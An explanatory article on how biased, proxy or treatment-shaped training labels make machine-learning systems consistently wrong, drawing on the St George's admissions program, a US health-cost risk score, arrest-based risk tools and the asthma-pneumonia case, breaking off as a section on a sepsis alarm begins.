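# How Biased, Flawed and Ambiguous Training Data Produce Consistent but Inappropriate Outputs in Machine Learning

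## How can a system be consistently wrong and still look competent?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs derive their rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Lenders use it to score loan applications, hospitals use it to rank patients, and developers use it to build the language models behind chatbots. Faulty examples can make a system erratic, which people tend to notice. They can also make it wrong in the same way every time, with output that looks orderly and scores well on the usual tests.

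An early case, from before machine learning was widely used, comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. The school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places, and its selectors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and a selector, studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms and wrote a program to do the same. He mainly wanted to save work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between selectors.

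*A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes the results. Franglen adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, though some later accounts wrongly report this figure as the share of identical decisions. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, A. Burke and J. Collier, told the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law, that the program was marking down women and people with non-European names.

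The commission's inquiry found that they were right. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost three on average. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving automated systems, lists the case under the heading "Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem".

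Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. If the panel's gradings already contained the penalty, a program without it would have matched them less closely than the 90–95% this one achieved, and would have looked worse by the school's own test.

The school's intake did not reveal the problem either, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, explains that non-Caucasian candidates earned the exam grades and got in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places. Of the non-Caucasian entrants, 37% came in that way, compared with 11% of the Caucasians. Some staff reviewed the program and noticed that it weighed names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that these rules would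 have only marginal effects and came from data on previous admissions, which was the source of the problem.

### Learning from labelled examples

Franglen fitted his program to the panel by hand, but machine learning automates the fitting. Runestone Academy, an open textbook publisher, gives the example of a system that recommends whether to grant a loan. The system's builders collect past cases and record some features of each, which are properties of the input that a model can use for its prediction, such as income, occupation, debt history and number of credit cards. They also give each case a label, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", which is the answer the model learns to reproduce. At St George's, the features were the entries on the application form, and the panel's grading served as the label.

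The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers. In the simplest sort, each feature has a weight, the formula adds up the weighted features, and a total above some threshold means "grant". Training begins with arbitrary weights. The computer runs an example through the formula, compares the output with the label, nudges the weights so that the output would have come out slightly closer, and goes on to the next example. Put as mathematics, training looks for the function f that makes this average as small as possible:

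(1/n) × Σ L( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ stands for the features of example i, yᵢ for its label, and L for a penalty that grows with the gap between output and label. The expression doesn't include the true answer, so training fits the model to a wrong label just as strongly as to a right one.

A model with enough adjustable numbers can also memorise its training examples, quirks included, and then do badly on new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting, and because of it a high score on the training examples means little. Builders therefore hold some examples back for testing. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* summarises the practice: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." Holding examples back matters even when nobody is training a model. *A Methodological Guide on Using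 Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that researchers who try several sets of instructions on one batch of examples and keep the best will get an inflated score on that batch, because part of the best set's lead is luck.

Testing on held-back examples can reveal memorising but not a fault that runs through the whole collection, because those examples come from the same place and the same people labelled them with the same habits. The score may then reflect consistency with the labelling process more than true predictive power, a concern that *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) raises about operational systems. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) draw three overlapping circles, which represent what the model has learned, what the data contain, and what the real world requires. Conventional testing examines the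 overlap of model and data. St George's ran such a test in 1979, when the computer and the selectors graded the same year's applicants. Although the applicants were new, the computer's grades were still compared with the selectors' grades.

Test scores still deserve some trust. Models that ranked high on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also ranked high on many other collections. Researchers even got the same ranking on a collection they had built from noisy web data to differ from ImageNet as much as possible. But the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes that the models' accuracy differed from one collection to another. A test score is therefore decent evidence that one model beats another and much weaker evidence of how often either will be right. Even the ranking can fail, depending on what sort of errors the labels contain.

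### Random and systematic error

A tired clerk who occasionally ticks the wrong box makes random errors, which have no consistent direction and average out over many cases. A clerk who ticks "reject" whenever a file contains a foreign diploma makes a systematic error, which recurs in the same direction for the same kind of case. This matches an older distinction in measurement theory between reliability, which is giving the same result for the same case, and validity, which is measuring what one means to measure. Random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) sets out. For example, a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too high every morning is reliable but not valid.

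Franglen's program was consistent in the sense that it always gave the same form the same score. It could remove the selectors' inconsistency while keeping their shared prejudice. It also passed a recognised check on validity, which is that a measurement should correlate with other measurements of the same thing, but the only other measurement available was the selection panel's.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, take the idea further and treat every human label as a measurement, a true value plus an error with three parts:

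label = true value + β + ρ + σ

The term β depends on the item, since a blurred picture or an ambiguous sentence can mislead even careful people. The term ρ depends on the annotator, the person assigning the label. In one illustration, an annotator without medical expertise twice marks a true claim about vitamin D deficiency and bone fractures as false. The term σ depends on the occasion, as when someone judges a claim about Venus correctly once and wrongly the next time, perhaps out of fatigue. Repetition averages out σ. Adding annotators averages out ρ too, but only if their habits differ, and it does not reduce β when an item misleads all of them in the same way.

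### A thousand files

Suppose a school has 1,000 old application files, 100 of them from people with a foreign diploma who all deserved a place. The clerks labeled those 100 files "reject" and labeled the other 900 correctly. A model that learns the clerks' pattern will agree with all 1,000 labels, but it will be wrong about every applicant with a foreign diploma.

Suppose instead that the clerks have no view on diplomas but mislabel 100 files through random mistakes. A model that learns the true rule will disagree with those 100 labels, and each disagreement will count as an error.

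| | Clerks reject all foreign diplomas | Clerks slip at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| What the model learns | the clerks' pattern | the true rule |
| Score against the labels | 100% | 90% |
| Files it gets right | 90% | 100% |
| Foreign diplomas it gets right | none | all |

The worse model scores higher, both across the two archives in the table and within the first archive alone. A faultless model would score 90% on the first archive, and a developer choosing by score would reject it. Holding back a fifth of the files for testing would not help, because those files carry the same marks. The 10% error rate is high and was chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports an average error rate of 3.3% across ten widely used test sets.

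A model can learn the true rule from labels that are wrong a tenth of the time because, among files of any given kind, the right labels usually outnumber the wrong ones. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time with three files of a kind and about 0.03% of the time with eleven. But for the foreign diplomas in the first archive, the label is wrong in every file, so the majority is wrong however many files there are.

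This can happen even if the clerks don't make the error every time. If they had wrongly rejected only 60 of the 100 foreign diplomas, a model that gives the most likely answer for each kind of file would still reject all 100. It would score 96% against the labels, while a faultless model would score 94%. If the clerks had wrongly rejected fewer than half, the model would accept all 100, and a faultless model would score higher than one that rejected them all.

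Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and consistent label errors using a small model that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They corrupted the training labels and left the test labels clean. Random errors in 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and random errors in 20% lowered it by 3.4 points. They then made the errors in the 20% consistent by replacing each corrupted answer with the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with it, and accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

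The evidence is thin. Each figure comes from a single run on messages that a language model wrote and labelled. The consistent errors were also more plausible than the others, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of consistency from that of plausibility. The results still suggest that the voting argument is too optimistic, because at 20% both kinds of error did damage even though the right labels had a clear majority. Khan and Misri tested against clean labels. If those labels had contained the same consistent errors, some of the model's mistakes would have counted as correct.

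### Why a bigger archive does not help

Collecting more data, the usual remedy for unreliable data, reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a panel grades one group of applicants 15 points too low on average, with a random scatter of 10 points around that figure. The average of n gradings will then be 15 points too low, give or take 10/√n. That margin is one point for 100 gradings and a tenth of a point for 10,000, but the 15-point error remains, so a large archive yields the wrong figure with great precision. A different kind of data would help, such as a few hundred files that an independent panel has graded without seeing names.

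Systematic error can do less harm than random error, though, when it affects every case equally. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* includes a simulation in which the true slope is 0.50. Random error lowered the estimated slope to 0.29. Adding one unit to every measurement left the estimate at 0.49, the same as with no error, because the order of the cases had not changed. Similarly, Franglen's program would not have changed anyone's place in the queue if it had taken 15 points off every applicant, but it took them off only some applicants.

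### Statistical, moral and legal bias

Statisticians would call those 15 points bias, meaning the gap between a procedure's average result and the true value. A shop's sales forecast that runs 5% high every week is biased in this sense, though it treats nobody unfairly. In ordinary moral talk, bias means prejudice or unfair preference, and the law uses narrower terms. On 29 February 1988, four days after the commission published its report, the government told Parliament that St George's accepted the "allegations of bias" as proven. In the same answer, printed in Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, the government reminded universities of their duty under the Race Relations Act 1976 to prevent "either direct or indirect discrimination". Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of race. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everybody when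 it disadvantages a racial group without sufficient justification.

A system can be biased in one of these senses and not in another. The penalty for a foreign name was no error relative to the panel's gradings, which it copied, but it was a large systematic error relative to academic merit, and it was discrimination in law. Maghool and Ceravolo treat bias as deviation from a chosen reference standard, which may be a data distribution, professional practice or a norm of fairness. On that view, calling a model unbiased is incomplete without naming the standard, and choosing one is only partly a technical matter. The commission could read the penalty in the program because Franglen had written it as an explicit rule. Later investigators often lack that advantage. A model trained on the same gradings might have spread the penalty over thousands of weights.

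### How systematic error gets into data

Several faults can put systematic error into a dataset or let a model find a wrong rule in it, and one dataset can have more than one of them. The sample may be skewed, as when a lender trains a model on people who appear in public records and then applies it to people who do not. The label may be a proxy that measures something other than what the builders care about, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient is. Records may reflect past decisions, so that the model learns how an institution used to choose, as it would have from the St George's gradings. A cue may accompany the right answer in the training data without making it right, and a model that relies on such a cue has learned a shortcut. A word, label, code or record may be ambiguous, with several meanings that lead a model to treat different things as the same.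 Finally, a dataset may be underspecified, so that several different rules fit its examples equally well and a good score cannot show which one the model has learned.

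## What happens when the label measures the wrong thing?

A hospital that wants a model to find its sickest patients has no direct measure of sickness, so the model's builders must choose a stand-in, or proxy label, from its bills, diagnosis codes and appointment records. Employers who want to predict ability often use past hiring decisions as the label. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes a British case in which the Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find benefit fraud but labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which covers honest mistakes as well as lies.

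Write Y for the quantity of interest and B for the distortion, so that the recorded label is Y + B. If the training penalty is the squared gap between output and label, the best possible function returns the average label among all cases with the same features X. Statisticians write that average as E[Y + B | X], and it splits into two parts:

E[Y + B | X] = E[Y | X] + E[B | X]

E[Y | X] is the prediction the builders wanted, and E[B | X] is the average distortion among cases with those features. More data and a better algorithm bring the model closer to the sum, distortion included. Measured against the true Y, the average squared error of this best possible model is

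E[ Var(Y | X) ] + E[ (E[B | X])² ]

Var(Y | X) is the spread of true values among cases that look alike to the model, and more informative features can reduce it. The squared distortion is zero only if B averages zero for every kind of case. If B has the same average for every kind of case, it shifts all predictions equally and leaves the ranking intact, but it can change the ranking if its average varies with the model's input features.

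### Equally ill, differently billed

Suppose a hospital serves two equally ill groups. Town patients live nearby and are billed $2,000 a year for each chronic condition. Rural patients live far away, miss appointments and are billed $1,500.

| Chronic conditions | Yearly cost, town | Yearly cost, rural |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 |

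A model that knows each patient's conditions and address can predict every bill to the dollar. If the hospital offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more, town patients qualify with four conditions, while rural patients need six. An auditor could check everyone with a predicted cost of $6,000, confirm that both groups did cost that much, and conclude that the score is accurate for both, even though the town patients have three conditions and the rural patients have four.

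If the groups were the same size, a cruder model that didn't use the address would predict $1,750 per condition. It would rank every patient correctly by illness, even though it would get every bill wrong.

### A health score that predicted spending

Something similar happened in American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and better coordination. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study for their data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

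Outsiders can rarely see how a commercial score works, but Obermeyer and colleagues, working with a large academic hospital, had the score's inputs, its outputs and the patients' later health. Their sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

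The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Test results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores. To see how this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

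Checking the score against its own label, recorded costs, would have revealed almost none of this, because the score was well calibrated for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so cost understated their illness relative to that of White patients. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Overall averages would have hidden this difference, because Black patients in the sample were more ill and so cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540).

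Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that difficulties with transport, work and childcare keep poorer patients away from clinics, and that trust and doctors' attitudes also matter. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

The manufacturer chose cost because the programmes aim partly to save money and insurers record spending reliably. The rest of the industry did the same. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

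Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models that differed only in their label, using two-thirds of the data for training and the remaining third for testing. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The illness model was worse at identifying high-cost patients, as its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

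A working model achieved the 26.7%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which is unknown when a model makes its prediction, so it does not measure the gain from relabelling.

The doctors who reviewed the scores had little effect on the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, and picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

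### Records of illness also record who seeks care

The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. Two of the same researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, had already raised the wider problem in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). They pointed out that health data measure both the label and the features imperfectly, so algorithms can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

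A stroke, for example, enters medical records only if the patient comes in and a doctor recognises it. A model trained on such records therefore partly predicts who seeks care and gets a diagnosis. A history of routine check-ups could raise a patient's predicted risk of stroke simply because people who go for check-ups also tend to go to hospital when something feels wrong.

The same reasoning applies to the comparison of 4.8 conditions with 3.8. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) although they were sicker, so doctors may have missed more of their conditions. If so, the true gap was larger than the measured one. The laboratory results are a partial check because a blood value does not depend on a doctor's diagnosis, but they exist only for patients whose tests were ordered.

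### Arrest as a label for crime

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk assessment tools. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person will commit a crime, but the label in the data is usually whether the police arrested the person again. Here Y is offending, and B is everything that makes an arrest more or less likely for the same conduct.

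*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites two studies that measured how police records misrepresent offending. One used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle, and found that because police were concentrated in certain areas, Black people delivering drugs were arrested at higher rates than white people doing the same. The other used mobile phone movements to estimate how often people were speeding, and found that the number of tickets differed between neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding. Arrests can also steer later patrols to the same places, which produces more arrests there.

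In the health study, researchers could compare cost with diagnoses and blood tests. Nobody can make a similar comparison for crime, because no record lists everyone who committed an offence, whether or not the police caught them.

A model may also enlarge a disparity in its labels. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tried to measure by how much. They used 60,789 records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates American defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica had published the records, which come from Broward County, Florida. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai divided the ratings into "high" and "low" and trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict each defendant's label.

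In the original data, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have the "high" label. In the model's predictions, they were 2.66 times as likely. The paper uses the inverse ratio, where 1 means equal rates. That ratio fell from 0.48 to 0.38, and the paper reports amplification as the 20.58% increase in its distance from 1.

The result goes in this direction because turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers can widen a gap between groups when most of one group falls on one side of the cutoff. The same thing happened with the foreign diplomas, where 60 wrong rejections became 100.

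The size of the effect is less certain. The label was COMPAS's rating, not re-arrest, so the experiment measures how much one model increases the disparity in another model's ratings. The main text counts ratings of six and above as high, but the appendix counts five and above. The paper also attributes 20.58% of the final disparity to the model and the rest to the data, but 20.58% is how much the disparity grew relative to its starting level. By the paper's own figures, the model added about 17% of the final disparity. An earlier study by one of the paper's two authors, using American mortgage applications from 2019, found an effect in the same direction.

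### Why more features can make predictions worse

Giving a model every available feature works when the label is the true outcome, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that it can fail when the label is a proxy. Builders commonly do this because they expect the model to use the helpful features and ignore the rest.

Take a simple model that uses features X and a complex one that uses X and an extra feature Z. Both learn to predict the proxy as well as their features allow. Their proof implies that, measured against the true outcome, the complex model's squared error exceeds the simple model's by

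E[ Var(complex prediction | X) ] − 2 × E[ Cov(complex prediction, Y | X) ]

The variance measures how much the extra feature spreads out the predictions for people who otherwise look alike. The covariance measures how far those changes follow the truth. If they don't follow it at all, the extra feature only adds error. The home address in the hospital example did this because it changed the predictions for patients with the same number of conditions but carried no information about how ill they were.

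When a model's prediction changes linearly with a feature Z, Z should be left out if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions.

Neighbourhood can mislead a model that predicts crime from arrest records. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area and the other in a lightly policed area. If the area has little effect on how people behave, the person from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. That person is therefore less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise that person's risk score when it should lower it.

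Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared a simple model with a more complex one on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used age and past arrests, and the complex one added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had reoffended, the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions about its link with neighbourhood. The simple model did better when they assumed that, at equal age and record, people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend. The complex model did better when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. Builders can compute how a feature relates to the proxy from their data, but they need other information to know how it relates to the true outcome.

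In health care, researchers could check predictions against a better measure than the label. Obermeyer and colleagues had released an artificial dataset that imitates the statistical patterns of their real one, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used it to train two models, both to predict cost. One used all 150 available features, and the other used 128 features describing current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. The researchers counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer features selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

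### Limiting the model to a rubric

The theorem specifies when to drop a feature but provides no practical way to find the harmful ones, especially when the input is free text. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose that experts instead list the criteria that should count. A language model then scores each file on every criterion, and the prediction model uses only those scores as input.

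Isley and colleagues tested the idea on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had given each application between 4 and 20 points. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then biased them by adding an average of b points for men and subtracting the same for women, with b between 0 and 2.5. Because they knew how much bias they had added, they could measure how much of it appeared in the model's outputs.

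One set of models used embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The researchers left out gender as a feature, but the text still contained clues to it. Given one application from a man and one from a woman, a model could identify from the embeddings which was which 99.6% of the time. Removing names, pronouns and similar cues lowered this only to 81.3%.

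The amount of bias a model inherits depends on how well its inputs reveal the group. For two versions of an application that differ only in their gender cues, Isley and colleagues derive

score gap = baseline gap + 2b × (how far the cues shift the inferred probability of being male)

The shift was 0.91, and the baseline gap of −0.64 slightly favoured women. At b = 2.5, the formula gives the male version an advantage of about 3.9 points on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. When the researchers selected the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, the share of women fell to almost zero.

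The researchers and the programme's admissions staff drew up a rubric of 396 items on matters such as coursework, grades, work experience and referees' comments. Models given only these items showed virtually no gap between male and female versions of an application. They were worse than the embedding models at predicting the corrupted scores but better at predicting the original ones. Choosing a model by its accuracy on the available labels would again have meant choosing the wrong one.

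The experiment's design favours the rubric in some respects. The artificial bias depended only on gender, which the rubric items barely reveal, and the original scores came from the same admissions office that helped to write the rubric. In a further simulation, Isley and colleagues rewarded applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric listed these subjects, so the models learned to favour those applicants, and the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew. A rubric also takes a lot of expert time, and the researchers have tried theirs on only one programme.

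### Checking what else a score predicts

Coston proposes a test for when nobody can observe the truth. The analyst names something the score should not predict, such as race, and checks whether the score predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts race. Measurement researchers call this property discriminant validity. For example, a depression questionnaire should track depression more closely than it tracks anxiety.

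The test uses cases held out from training. For each outcome separately, the analyst converts the score into the probabilities that best fit that outcome, then penalizes each person's predicted probability according to how far it was from what happened. The score passes if the penalties for the forbidden outcome are larger than those for the intended ones by more than chance would explain. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

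Coston tried the test on a model that used admission test results and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would finish their first year above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which had the smallest of the four penalties for 91% of the students.

That 91% probably overstates the problem, because 93% of the students in the data were white, and such a lopsided outcome is easy to predict. With the logarithmic penalty that Coston used, a forecast that uses no information about individual students has an average penalty of 0.25 if it gives everyone a 93% chance of being white, and 0.69 if it gives everyone a 50% chance of being above the median.

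Coston argues that the conversion step removes the effect of such base rates, but a worthless score would convert to exactly these two forecasts and fail the test. Another of Coston's models also failed, even though it was trained to hide race and its correlation with race was only 0.10.

The original model is still concerning on a measure that doesn't depend on the mix of students. It scored a randomly chosen white student above a randomly chosen non-white one 89% of the time, but it scored a student with above-median first-year grades above one with below-median grades only 63% of the time.

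Coston also tested the COMPAS ratings, with re-arrest as the intended outcome. The ratings missed the threshold for race very narrowly and also did not pass for being under 25. The base-rate problem affects the age result too, because people under 25 were a minority. In the comparison of random pairs, the ratings separated re-arrested defendants from others 70% of the time and under-25s from older defendants 69% of the time. A pass would have shown that the ratings track re-arrest more closely than age or race but, as Coston points out, not whether re-arrest is a good measure of crime.

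### When is a proxy good enough?

Every measurable label is a proxy, so cost and arrest can be defended as labels on that ground. Obermeyer and colleagues say there is no single precise way to measure health, and a builder who rejected all proxies would have nothing to train on. But some proxies do much less damage than others, and the formula at the start of this section helps to tell them apart.

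A proxy label is usually safe unless it differs between people with the same true value in a way that the model can detect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when the proxy is the truth plus noise unrelated to any of the features, extra information improves predictions of both the proxy and the truth. Medical cost is an unsafe proxy for illness because costs for equally ill patients differed by $1,801 a year by race, and the claims data evidently contained enough information for the model to reproduce that difference without a field for race.

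Even when a proxy correlates strongly with the truth overall, using it can greatly change who is selected. In the relabelling experiment, the models trained on cost and on illness each predicted the other's outcome reasonably well, but the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the illness model. Builders should therefore compare proxy and truth near the decision threshold for each subgroup. This requires a better label for some cases, but not many. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a subset of people, which can be too small for training but large enough to show which features do harm.

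Whether a label measures the wrong thing also depends on the decision it is used for. An insurer planning next year's budget needs to predict cost itself, but a hospital that uses cost to decide which patients get a nurse is treating it as a proxy for medical need.

Even an accurate label may not identify the people a programme would help. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from extra care, and schools assume much the same of pupils at risk of dropping out. Liu and colleagues describe a system in Wisconsin that predicts which pupils will drop out but seems to have had little or no effect on their success. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that an advising scheme that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points.

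Re-arrest is among the hardest labels to defend. For the same conduct, the chance of re-arrest varies with policing, and researchers cannot collect a sample that records true offending to compare the label with. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend simulating the true outcome under many plausible assumptions and checking whether the same model performs best each time.

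## What happens when past decisions shaped the data?

A label can be misleading even when it measures the right thing. Whether a patient died is one of the clearest labels in medicine, but it depends partly on the treatment, which doctors choose using many of the same features that a model uses. Medical records therefore show outcomes under past decisions, while a model meant to change those decisions needs to predict outcomes under new ones.

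### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which compute predictions through layers of weighted sums that people can't easily interpret. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers judged the neural networks too risky to use on real patients and used logistic regression instead.

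They did so because of a less accurate program that produced a set of rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than others. This was true of the data, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. People with asthma often seek care sooner, as Caruana (2017) noted in a later talk. Doctors also considered asthma patients with pneumonia to be at very high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The 46 features that Caruana and colleagues list for one of the project's datasets include asthma but not intensive care, so a model trained on them could only link the good results to asthma.

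A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent asthma patients home, which would have taken away the treatment that kept their death rate low. The records give an estimate of

P(death | asthma, usual treatment)

but the hospital needed

P(death | asthma, sent home).

If doctors rarely sent such patients home, collecting more records of the same kind would not provide the second number. Testing the model on held-back patients would not have revealed the error either, because the same doctors had treated them in the same way.

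The neural networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women also received intensive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but as a single negative weight that a person could see and change.

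Caruana and colleagues later analyzed data from 14,199 of the project's patients with a more flexible kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, but had not yet confirmed it. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they believe the old neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern.

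This model's readability did not reduce its accuracy. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a popular method that is much harder to read. But readability only helps if the reader knows enough medicine to find a pattern suspicious, and fixing the model also requires outside knowledge. Deleting the asthma term removes asthma's effect on the prediction, so the model still understates the risk if asthma makes pneumonia worse.

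### What a test order reveals

One of the curves showed a less obvious effect of doctors' decisions. Most patients had a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, because the dataset used zero for tests that weren't done. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, apparently because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked healthy.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how common this is. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to check how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22 were associated with better survival and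 included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol.

The time a test was ordered often predicted survival better than its result did. Among patients whose white blood cells were counted at 4 am and came out normal, 85.4% survived the three years. Among those tested at 4 pm, survival was 93.0% with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high one. Doctors mostly see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The researchers compared models that used the time of day, the day of the week and the testing history with models that used the test's value. For 174 tests, at least one of the two predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of those tests, the timing model was more accurate than the value model.

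Each of these models used a single type of test, so the results do not show that timing would outweigh biology in a model with hundreds of features. Agniel and colleagues regard the timing as real information about the patient, not as noise to remove. But it can mislead an analyst who mistakes it for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes one such mistake. Researchers attributed a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body clock, and later work found that part of it arose because hospitals tested sicker patients more often.

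Discarding patients with sparse records creates a different problem, because the patients who remain are mostly sick. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Those in the fourth class of a standard illness scale had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest.

Whether a model should use doctors' behaviour depends on its purpose. A hospital forecasting how many beds it will need can use every sign of a doctor's concern. A model meant to alert the doctor adds little if it relies on the doctor already being concerned.

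### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic record systems, built a sepsis alarm that recalculates each patient's risk several times an hour. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

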